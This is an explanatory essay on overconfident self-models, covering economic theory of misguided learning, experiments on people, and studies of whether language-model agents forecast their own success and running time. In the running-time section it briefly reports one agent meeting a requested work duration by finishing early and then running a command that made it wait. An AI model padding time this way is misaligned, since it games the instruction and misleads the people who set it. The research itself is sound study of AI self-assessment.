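Heidhues and colleagues show that an agent's long-run action is best however wrong it is about itself essentially only when output behaves as if it depended on just the action and a single summary S(a, φ) of ability a and the external factor φ. Ability and the external factor are then not separately identifiable, meaning that no amount of data on output could tell them apart. This is normally an obstacle to learning, but here it protects the agent, because its error about the external factor can fully cancel its error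 about ability. The errors can't cancel when the division of work matters, because a more able program should leave the crew less work and a more able crew should get more. Self-defeating learning can also occur when ability and the external factor push the best action in the same direction, if ability affects that action much less.

Ghosh gives another example of a harmless mistake. An agent observes a quantity that, in each period, equals a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. The agent wrongly assumes that the shocks are normally distributed, but in the long run it still estimates the fraction correctly.

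### Whether the agent could notice

A careful agent might test its model by subtracting the output the model predicts from the actual output and checking whether the difference looks like ordinary noise. Heidhues and colleagues show that in the long run, the difference looks exactly like ordinary noise for an overconfident agent, so the agent passes this test even with infinite data.

The courier passes the test because it has stopped varying its action. With k = 0.5 it ends up at e = −2, where it expects −1 and gets −1. If it went back to e = 0 for a few weeks, it would expect 1 − 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −2 but average 0. No value of φ could explain both results as long as the courier assumed its skill was 1. Its early records already contain results from e = 0, but they make up a shrinking share of the data. Heidhues and colleagues couldn't determine whether a test that accounted for how fast the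 beliefs settled would catch the error, and they doubt that a typical person would run one. A program that keeps all its records could compare old and new results with little computation, but it would have to initiate the comparison.

The program doesn't have to begin with a fixed opinion of itself, either. Suppose it is unsure of its skill and also gets a daily measure of its own contribution relative to the rest of the output,

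r = a − (φ − L(e − φ)).

Adding this to the score gives q + r = 2a, so half the average of the sum should equal the program's skill. But if the measure is biased by 2 points in the program's favour and the program doesn't know this, it will overrate itself by 1 and misjudge the crew exactly as before. Heidhues and colleagues cite evidence that people take too much credit. For example, when Ross and Sicoly asked married couples in 1979 what share of various chores each did, the answers typically added up to more than 100 per cent.

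### Considering another model

A clever agent might consider that it overrates itself. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studied an agent that uses one model but compares it with a rival. At each step, the agent computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival model divided by their probability under the current model. If this ratio exceeds a threshold α > 1, the agent switches to the rival. It can switch back later by the same rule.

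Ba found that a model can persist against every possible rival exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model might settle into permanently. Persisting means that, from some starting beliefs, the agent has a positive probability of eventually keeping the model for good. Every correct model can persist in this way, and so can some wrong ones.

In Ba's example, a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Average output is (effort + ability) × return, and the worker's payoff is output minus half the square of effort. The true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, so the best effort is 2. The worker believes his ability is 3 and the return is 1, 2 or 3. Once he concludes that the return is 1, he chooses an effort of 1 and expects an average output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4. The true average is (1 + 1) × 2, which is also 4, so his results give him no reason to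 switch to the correct model. He keeps choosing an effort of 1 and earns an average payoff of 3.5, although an effort of 2 would earn him 4.

How firmly the worker holds on to his model depends on his initial beliefs. If he starts out almost certain that the return is 1, his model predicts the data as well as the true model does, and a rival model can do better only by luck. The probability that a rival ever predicts the data α times as well as the true model is at most 1/α, so with a threshold of 20, the worker has at most about a 5 per cent chance of ever switching.

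If he starts out less certain, his model scores lower against a rival because it gave some probability to returns of 2 and 3. Ba proves that a model can persist against every rival only if it starts with a probability of at least 1/α on the hypotheses that hold in such an equilibrium. A worker who gives the three possible returns equal probability would need a threshold α of at least 3. Ba concludes that anyone who wants to change a decision-maker's mind should propose the alternative early, before beliefs become entrenched. But switching models doesn't guarantee an improvement. The rival in Ba's proof keeps the original model's equilibrium beliefs and gives the truth only a negligible probability.

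Ba's agent also never chooses an action to find out which model is right. Ba defends this assumption for complex settings in which people rarely change their model, but it is a strong assumption for a capable agent. If the worker tried an effort of 2 for a while, the predicted output would be (2 + 3) × 1 = 5 under his own model and (2 + 1) × 2 = 6 under the correct one. He already knows about the alternative, so a short trial would be enough to tell the two models apart.

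Separate evidence about ability would have the same effect. In another example, a worker whose true ability is 1 believes it is 2, and gets regular performance reviews that average the square of his ability. He expects an average of 4 and gets 1, whatever effort he makes. His model has no self-confirming equilibrium, so he would give it up for at least one rival model. He might still keep it if he considers only certain small changes to it, such as ones that still put his ability at least as high as his colleague's.

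Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to persist in this way, because pessimism about the external factor reinforces itself when the agent overrates its ability and corrects itself when the agent underrates its ability. This might help explain why overconfidence is so common, even without assuming that people enjoy thinking well of themselves. The asymmetry doesn't extend to optimism in general. In Ba's model of investors, extreme pessimism about the stock market is the more persistent error, because pessimists stay out while optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

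### Tests on people

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men, most of them students, at the University of Bonn in 2017. The men took an intelligence test and, a week later, made choices that revealed where they thought they ranked. Of the 171, 79 overrated their rank, by about 30 percentage points on average, 79 underrated it, and 13 got it right.

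They then had to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. Each man played six rounds, with a new number and four guesses in each. The payoff from a guess e was

20 + 0.8 × (28.6A + Φ − 0.48 |e − Φ|),

where Φ is the hidden number and A is the man's true rank, from 0 to 1. This is the courier's score on a different scale, with k = 0.48. After each guess the men saw their payoff with a little noise added. They also had tables showing which combinations of rank and number could have produced it, so they didn't have to do the algebra and were free to reconsider their rank.

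In half the rounds, the feedback depended on the latest guess. In the other half, the control rounds, it always depended on the first guess, which the experimenters had advised everyone to set at 0. A man who overrated his rank could still draw the wrong conclusion in the control rounds, but his later guesses couldn't make the feedback worse. The table shows the average error of each guess compared with that of the first guess. Negative numbers mean the guesses became too low.

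| Guess | Overconfident, feedback on latest guess | Overconfident, control rounds | Underconfident, feedback on latest guess | Underconfident, control rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −3.7 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Third | −4.2 | −3.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | −4.5 | −3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The results matched the prediction. Overconfident men's guesses moved further from the truth when those guesses affected the feedback, though the change from the third guess to the fourth was not statistically significant. Underconfident men overshot the correct number and then moved back toward it. Men who had judged their rank correctly found the number almost at once. Most of the overconfident men's error appeared at the second guess, before the feedback could reflect any mistaken action. By the fourth guess, the self-defeating part of the process had added about 1.8 to their error.

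The overconfident men's errors were about 40 per cent smaller than the theory predicted. The theory assumes they never change their opinion of themselves, but many did. Their average overestimate fell from 29 to 16.5 percentage points over the session, although nearly 80 per cent of them still overrated themselves at the end. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for these changes, the model explained 73.5 per cent of the variation in later guesses, up from 52 per cent.

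A year later, the experiment was repeated with 155 men whose payoffs depended on another person's rank. Men who overrated this person made smaller errors than men who had overrated themselves. Their fourth guesses were 1.1 closer to the hidden number, and 27 per cent ended with an accurate view of the rank, compared with 18 per cent. Men who underrated the rank, by contrast, were more likely to correct their opinion when it was about themselves. Self-esteem therefore seems to keep overconfidence going, but misguided learning persisted without it, so an agent with no self-esteem to protect could still make this mistake.

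Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, found a much weaker effect. They recruited 226 people online and kept the 189 who passed attention checks. Participants took five verbal reasoning quizzes of eight questions each. They knew that a computer would mark a fixed proportion of their correct answers wrong, but not that the proportion was half. They saw only their marks, each of which earned them five cents. After each quiz they bid to take another, which would pay 20 cents for every correct answer. The bid showed how many answers they thought they could get right, and dividing their mark by that number gave their implied belief about the proportion of correct answers the computer accepted.

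By this measure, overconfident participants believed after both the first and fifth quizzes that the marker accepted about 31 per cent of correct answers. These two estimates did not differ significantly, but those after the second, third and fourth quizzes were significantly lower than the first. In a statistical model that allowed for each person's previous belief, the estimated effect of learning was about one percentage point per quiz, or five over the experiment. Overconfident participants also cut the time they spent on each successive quiz by about 14 seconds more than the others did, but this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

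As the theory predicts, overconfident people initially thought the marker much harsher than it was. But the results give little support to the prediction that this mistake keeps growing. Marray and colleagues suggest that people may have cared little about their ability at such quizzes and so revised their opinion of it more readily. They add that if the effect is generally this small, correcting people's overconfidence might not be worthwhile.

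The results did not confirm the theory for underconfident people, whose beliefs about the marker should have become less spread out over the five quizzes. The spread fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. This group had only 40 people, and some of them had judged their scores correctly, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

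## Do current AI systems know what they can do?

In the experiments on people, researchers had to infer what the subjects thought of their own ability from their bids and choices. Researchers can ask an AI system how likely it is to succeed at a task and then let it try. Most of the systems they have studied are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in words or computer code. A model becomes an agent when its developers let it run commands, see the results and continue for many steps.

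Nearly all these systems predict higher success rates than they achieve. That leaves open whether overconfidence shrinks as models improve, whether a better model is still less overconfident when tasks are chosen so that both models succeed equally often, and whether a model estimates its limits more accurately after failing.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the courier program states the chance that each of five parcels will arrive on time.

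| Parcel | Stated chance | Stated chance minus 0.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | On time |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Late |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | On time |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Late |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Late |

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if a program forecasts whether parcels will arrive on time, about 70 per cent of the parcels to which it gives a 70 per cent chance should do so. If its average forecast is 70 per cent but only 40 per cent of the parcels arrive on time, the program is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

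Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a random success had a higher forecast than a random failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two successes and three failures here make six pairs. Parcel 1 had a higher forecast than all three failures and parcel 3 had a higher forecast than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

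Subtracting 0.3 from every forecast removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the forecasts stay in the same order. A program that forecast 0.4 every time would not be overconfident either, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Good decisions need both. Suppose each delivery pays $1 if it is on time and costs $1 if it is late, so the courier should accept only deliveries that are more likely than not to be on time. With its original forecasts, it accepts all five and loses $1. With the lowered forecasts, it accepts only parcel 1 and earns $1. The program that always forecasts 0.4 accepts nothing and earns nothing, while one with perfect forecasts would earn $2.

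The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The original forecasts score 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 every time, and the lowered forecasts score 0.16.

### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short programming tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to start solving yet, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in one attempt. They also warned it that failing later would be a very serious mistake. In a separate step, they gave the model the task and tested its code. They used models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Some of these models can reason privately before answering, but the researchers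 turned this off so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models within each family by their scores on general tests of ability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up the ranking, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure. However, the Claude models had more room to improve, since most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

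### Whether failure corrects the forecasts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Everything from earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The researchers told the model in its instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more careful in future.

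Barkan and colleagues built the series from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. For two models that came out later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit this split. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and the researchers used each sequence once. Half the contracts were therefore within a model's ability, and a model that accepted all of them would break even.

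At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its chance of success was still above one half. This alone doesn't prove that the models ignored the evidence, because eight results are not many. If a model starts with a forecast of 85 per cent and gives it the same weight as ten earlier results, then after four successes and four failures its forecast should be (8.5 + 4)/18, or about 69 per cent. But GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly moved, and it kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earning about nothing.

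Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less confident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned a good deal more with experience. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so they had mostly learned to accept fewer contracts rather than to tell which ones they could solve. Accepting fewer contracts raises profits only if a model can already discriminate to some extent. A model that accepts 70 per cent of the solvable contracts and 30 per cent of the others earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract, whereas one that accepts half of each earns nothing on average.

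The overconfident agent in the last section misread its results because it could blame the crew that shared the work. Here each model wrote its code alone, but some still learned little. A model that underrated itself would have a different problem, because models saw no results for contracts they declined.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their stated probabilities. They found that the models followed a consistent rule. At any given level of profit, a model accepted nearly all the contracts above some threshold probability and declined nearly all those below it. The threshold reveals a utility function. If an agent with profit w has a threshold of p, it is indifferent at that point between accepting and declining, so

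p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 0.75 at zero profit means that 0.75 + 0.25 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −3. Losing a dollar then counts three times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues worked out each model's whole utility function this way. For all the models, utility increased with profit, and all were risk-averse. They conclude that the models chose approximately rationally and did badly because their estimates were too high.

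Of the five places where an error can enter a decision, the fault lay in the self-model, not the final choice. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The instructions were to maximise profit, which requires a threshold of 0.5. An agent that states a 0.75 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5, and accepts only above 0.75, makes the same choices as a well-calibrated agent that maximises profit. The apparent risk aversion could therefore be a partial correction for inflated estimates, and the choices are consistent with either explanation.

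### During and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better as they work on a task, using about 500 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. An agent could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program, and after each one it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. For most of the ten models, the forecasts didn't improve as the researchers had expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at forecasting than the others, and were sometimes worse.

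In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success before the work began, after reading the record of a quarter, half or three quarters of the work, or after seeing the finished repair. The table gives the average estimates.

| | Actual success | After 25% of the work | After 50% | After 75% | Finished repair |
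|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, so much that Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated its chances. But confidence fell about as much for repairs that would work as for those that wouldn't. At the three-quarter mark, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance level) was 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro had improved, to 0.64. Confidence rose again when the judge saw a complete and plausible repair.

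All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 beforehand and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that, if the pattern is real, a finished repair may draw attention to how reasonable it looks and away from how hard the task was. In one case, a judge that had seen only the task gave a 45 per cent chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent wouldn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the repair, which failed, the judge raised its estimate to 82 per cent.

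When the judge was asked to look for bugs, the share of failed repairs that received an estimate of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent. For one repair to a library catalogue, the estimate was 85 per cent in an ordinary review but 25 per cent in a review that searched for faults, which found that another part of the program would still drop the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by nearly the same amount, which an engineer could have achieved by adjusting the ordinary estimates to match past results. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for the bad repairs. This would mean that the models had become better at telling good repairs from bad ones, but the differences might be due to chance.

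Bias towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence, because each judge was overconfident about every model's repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than other models', but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs higher than its own.

### Problems a model chose for itself

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis. The list was to include only conjectures that the model estimated it had at least an even chance of settling within a session or two, with a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on the list for nearly three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that turned out to have been settled before the forecasts, and five whose wording was faulty or left a loophole.

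For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found 9. A proof-checking program verified them, although some of the formal proofs assume geometric facts that the program's library doesn't yet contain. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 0.5 every time.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share settled |
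|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The forecasts still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few attempts would do well to start with the conjectures that received the highest forecasts. But with only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, and several of the nine were closely related problems settled by the same method.

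When the model failed, it had often mistaken a promising first step for most of a proof. It estimated a 90 per cent chance of proving one conjecture because it could reduce the conjecture to a set of inequalities, but it then couldn't prove the inequalities.

The gap of 51 points comes from problems the model chose by its own confidence, so it does not measure how overconfident the model is about mathematics in general. Suppose a program looks at 600 conjectures and has a 10 per cent chance of settling each. It gives 100 of them a probability of 0.6 and the other 500 a probability of zero. Its average forecast is 0.1, which is correct, so it isn't overconfident over the whole set. But if it lists only the conjectures to which it gives at least 0.5, the average forecast on the list is 0.6 and it settles only a tenth of them. This is the optimizer's curse applied to an agent's estimates of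 its own ability, since choosing the highest estimates also chooses those that are too high.

Selection does not fully explain the gap between the model's forecasts and its results. If its probabilities were calibrated at every level, it would settle 60 per cent of the conjectures to which it gave 0.6, however anyone drew up the list. The experiment therefore shows that the model's high forecasts in this field are unreliable. To find out whether its forecasts are also too high on average, researchers would need its forecasts for the conjectures it left out.

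The gap on projects the model selected may be the one that matters in practice, because an agent that picks its own projects will choose those it expects to succeed at, as this model did.

### Running time

An agent can also misjudge how long a task will take it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to automated research. It then timed each agent on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit.

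| | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times |

These agents tend to overrate their chance of success but underrate their speed, so they aren't optimistic about every aspect of their performance. People usually make the opposite mistake about speed and expect to finish sooner than they do, which is called the planning fallacy.

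The forecasts tracked the length of the task, typically rising by a factor of about 8 to 13 when a task took ten times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol's main error was consistently overestimating by a factor of about three, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of the error. Running time also depends on how fast a company's servers run the model, which the model cannot observe beforehand.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents could judge a run more accurately once it was finished. When GPT-5.6 Sol could see the record of the session, its estimate of how long the run had taken was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Removing the timestamps and other clues raised that factor to 5.4, and to about 2.6 for the other two agents. The agents' accuracy had depended on reading the time from their records, not on any sense of duration.

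Controlling one's time is a separate skill. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet its forecasts were no better than Fable's. It sometimes met the requested time by finishing early and then running a command that made it wait.

### Whether stronger models are less overconfident

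*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that stronger models judge themselves better. It tested three models on two sets of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, such as configuring a server. The models were GLM-5.2, one of the strongest that anyone can download; Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device; and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B after further training on such tasks. Each model stated its chance of success before it started. In the table, the forecast equals the success rate plus the overconfidence.

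| | Easier set: success | Forecast | Overconfidence | Harder set: success | Forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On both sets, overconfidence falls as the models get stronger. But overconfidence is the gap between a model's forecast and its actual success rate, so it can fall without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always forecasts 80 per cent will become less overconfident simply by succeeding more often. This seems to explain much of the fall on the easier set, where GLM-5.2 succeeded 31 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5-9B but its forecast was only 6 points higher. On one task, both models forecast an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

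When the same models moved to the harder set of tasks, each lowered its average forecast by nearly as much as its success rate fell. Their forecasts seem to reflect the difficulty of a set of tasks fairly well, but the models' own ability much less accurately.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 38 kinds of task. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after answering. On standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed as the models got larger, but on hard tasks it stayed wide even for the large ones. The size of the gap depends on how one converts the ratings to probabilities. Models whose confidence stayed high whether or not they were right would produce the same pattern.

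Testing whether stronger models predict their own success more accurately requires tasks that are equally hard for the models being compared. The terminal tasks allow a rough comparison. GLM-5.2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time on the harder set and was overconfident by 15 points, while Tmax-9B succeeded 55 per cent of the time on the easier set and was overconfident by 22. Both forecast 77 per cent, so GLM-5.2's higher success rate accounts for the whole difference. But Tmax-9B was overconfident by 24 points on the harder set, compared with 38 for Qwen3.5-9B on the easier one, although Tmax-9B succeeded less often. Since a higher success rate can't explain that gap, it is some evidence of a real improvement in self-prediction. However, the evidence comes from one pair of closely related models tested on different tasks.

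The contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment were closer to equally difficult for each model, because every model could complete exactly half of them. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than all the Sonnet models despite belonging to a larger and more expensive line. The contracts also required less self-knowledge than usual. The original models all succeeded or all failed on each task, so a model could do well just by recognising what is hard for models in general.

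Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, because someone who is good at a task may find it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking. It divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of performance on the task. The ratio shows how well a person or model uses the information it has. Most of the studies of AI agents report only raw AUROC and overconfidence, which mix self-knowledge with skill.

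Overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks can therefore fall as models become more capable, then return when people give the better models harder work. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra is far more capable than the models tested with the programming contracts, but its forecasts were 51 points too high on conjectures at the edge of its ability. Part of that error may come from how the conjectures were selected.

Extra computation also improves a model's work more than its ability to judge that work. In a single attempt on the easier terminal tasks, GLM-5.2's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than Tmax-9B's. When Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked, the difference shrank to 8 points. But an agent that makes 32 attempts has to decide which one to submit. When choosing from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, a random pick was correct 42 per cent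 of the time. Qwen3.5-9B itself chose correctly 54 per cent of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge would have reached 85 per cent. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its attempts successful, although only one had worked.

The wording of the question matters too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate the effort a task had taken as well as their confidence in the answer. The effort ratings predicted failure better in most cases and were less over-optimistic. Larger models also gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks, as expected if the ratings reflect their own ability. Confidence ratings apparently leave out some of the information models have about their limits. Not all models act on this information. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline questions after considering the effort required, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on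 the questions it answered was 39 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when it had to answer everything. Gemini 3 Flash gave informative ratings but declined so few questions that its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, an exception to Barkan and colleagues' finding that models act sensibly on their own estimates.

### Training a model to assess itself

If developers reward a model only for solving problems, there is little reason to expect its ability to judge which ones it can solve to keep up. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained this judgment directly in six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering a question, the model had to choose between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. To determine the right choice, the researchers had the model attempt each question five times.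 They counted a mathematics question as within its ability if at least one attempt succeeded. For science questions, which were multiple choice and so easier to guess, they required at least three.

Yang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right choice from examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes out its reasoning, makes a choice, and receives +1 if the choice was right and −1 if it was wrong. Training a model to assess its own ability can also change that ability, so they measured it again after training. Models fine-tuned to reproduce only the choice, without any reasoning, kept on average 34 per cent of their original performance in mathematics and 20 per cent in science, so they were learning to assess an ability they had largely lost. Reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged.

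The next table shows how well two of the models, after reinforcement learning, chose which questions to try to solve. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and averages how accurately a model identifies the questions it can solve and the ones it can't. A model that tries to solve every question scores 0 for identifying the ones it can't. Before training, both models tried to solve every coding problem.

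| Test subject | Model | Untrained | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7 billion | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 4 billion | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Coding | 1.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Coding | 4 billion | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The skill transferred to subjects that the training didn't cover. Transfer was weakest when the larger model was trained on mathematics and tested on science, where it gained less than half as much as it did from training on science. On a separate set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model chose to solve 91 per cent of the easiest and 6 per cent of the hardest.

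Such a model might have learned only which problems are hard in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues had an unrelated model write 32 solutions to each coding problem. They then made a rule that skipped the problems this other model failed most often, skipping as many as the trained model did. The trained model still scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the rule, although it had seen only the text of each problem. Its choices also matched its own success rate much more closely than they matched the other model's success rate. So it had learned something about its own abilities, though the size of the advantage suggests that general difficulty explains much of its success.

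The result also bears on whether failure corrects overconfidence. Nine contracts in a conversation changed some models a little and others hardly at all, whereas models trained on thousands of results changed a lot. The evidence so far covers only small models and questions with short, checkable answers. Nobody has shown that the same training would work on a leading model that spends days on a task, where each result is much harder to collect. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether a model's ability to monitor itself is one general skill or a separate skill for each kind of task.

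On long tasks, an agent also needs to judge whether its current attempt will succeed, because it may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. In two sets of measurements, untrained agents' confidence predicted success across different tasks with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74. Across attempts at the same task, the AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.40 at the first step, so confidence was no useful guide to which attempts would fail. Over all the steps of an attempt, the AUROC was 0.65 in both sets. A rule based only on the number of steps taken did better, at 0.75 and 0.68.

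## The difficulty of modelling oneself

Training improved some models' judgement of their own abilities, and more training might improve it further. But no agent can have a complete model of itself that it can also use to make decisions. If the courier program filled its memory with a detailed description of that memory, it would have no room left for information about the roads. If it tried to find out which road it will take by running a copy of itself, the copy would run another copy, and so on, and the program would never choose a road.

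An agent can get round part of this difficulty. A program's text may be short, and a standard technique called quining lets programmers write a program that has access to its own text. But an agent that knows its own text still faces an obstacle to predicting what it will do, and extra memory and speed don't remove it.

### Predictions that the agent can consult

Let P be a program that reads the text of any courier program and predicts "motorway" or "back road". We can then write a courier program D that works as follows.

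1. Run P on D's own text.
2. If P outputs "motorway", take the back road.
3. If P outputs "back road", take the motorway.

Whatever the predictor P outputs about D is wrong, and if P never outputs anything, D never sets off. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It holds for every predictor, however powerful, because we can build a new D around any of them.

Someone else can still predict D perfectly by running P and naming the other road, as long as D never sees this second prediction. The limit therefore applies only to predictions the agent can see before it acts, but those are the ones it would use to plan. Agents sometimes have good reason to defy predictions as D does, for example when an opponent benefits from guessing their next move.

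An agent that always does what it is predicted to do has the opposite problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which prediction to reveal. Suppose the motorway is worth 80 to the courier and the back road 70. If the predictor announces "back road", the courier takes the back road and the prediction comes true. Had it announced "motorway", that prediction would also have come true, and the courier would have been 10 points better off. An accurate prediction of one's own behaviour can therefore lead to a bad choice. The courier would do better to decide in advance which predictions to follow.

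### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his head and affects it only by pressing buttons, so he can choose well by working out what each sequence of buttons would do and picking the best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same materials, so she can't store an exact model of it, and her own decision is one of the facts she has to model. Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one.

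AIXI, the idealised agent that got stuck with a bad prior, is dualistic, meaning that it is defined as separate from its environment. Its hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Its predictions would still be nearly as good as those of any computable predictor. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume the true environment is among its hypotheses.

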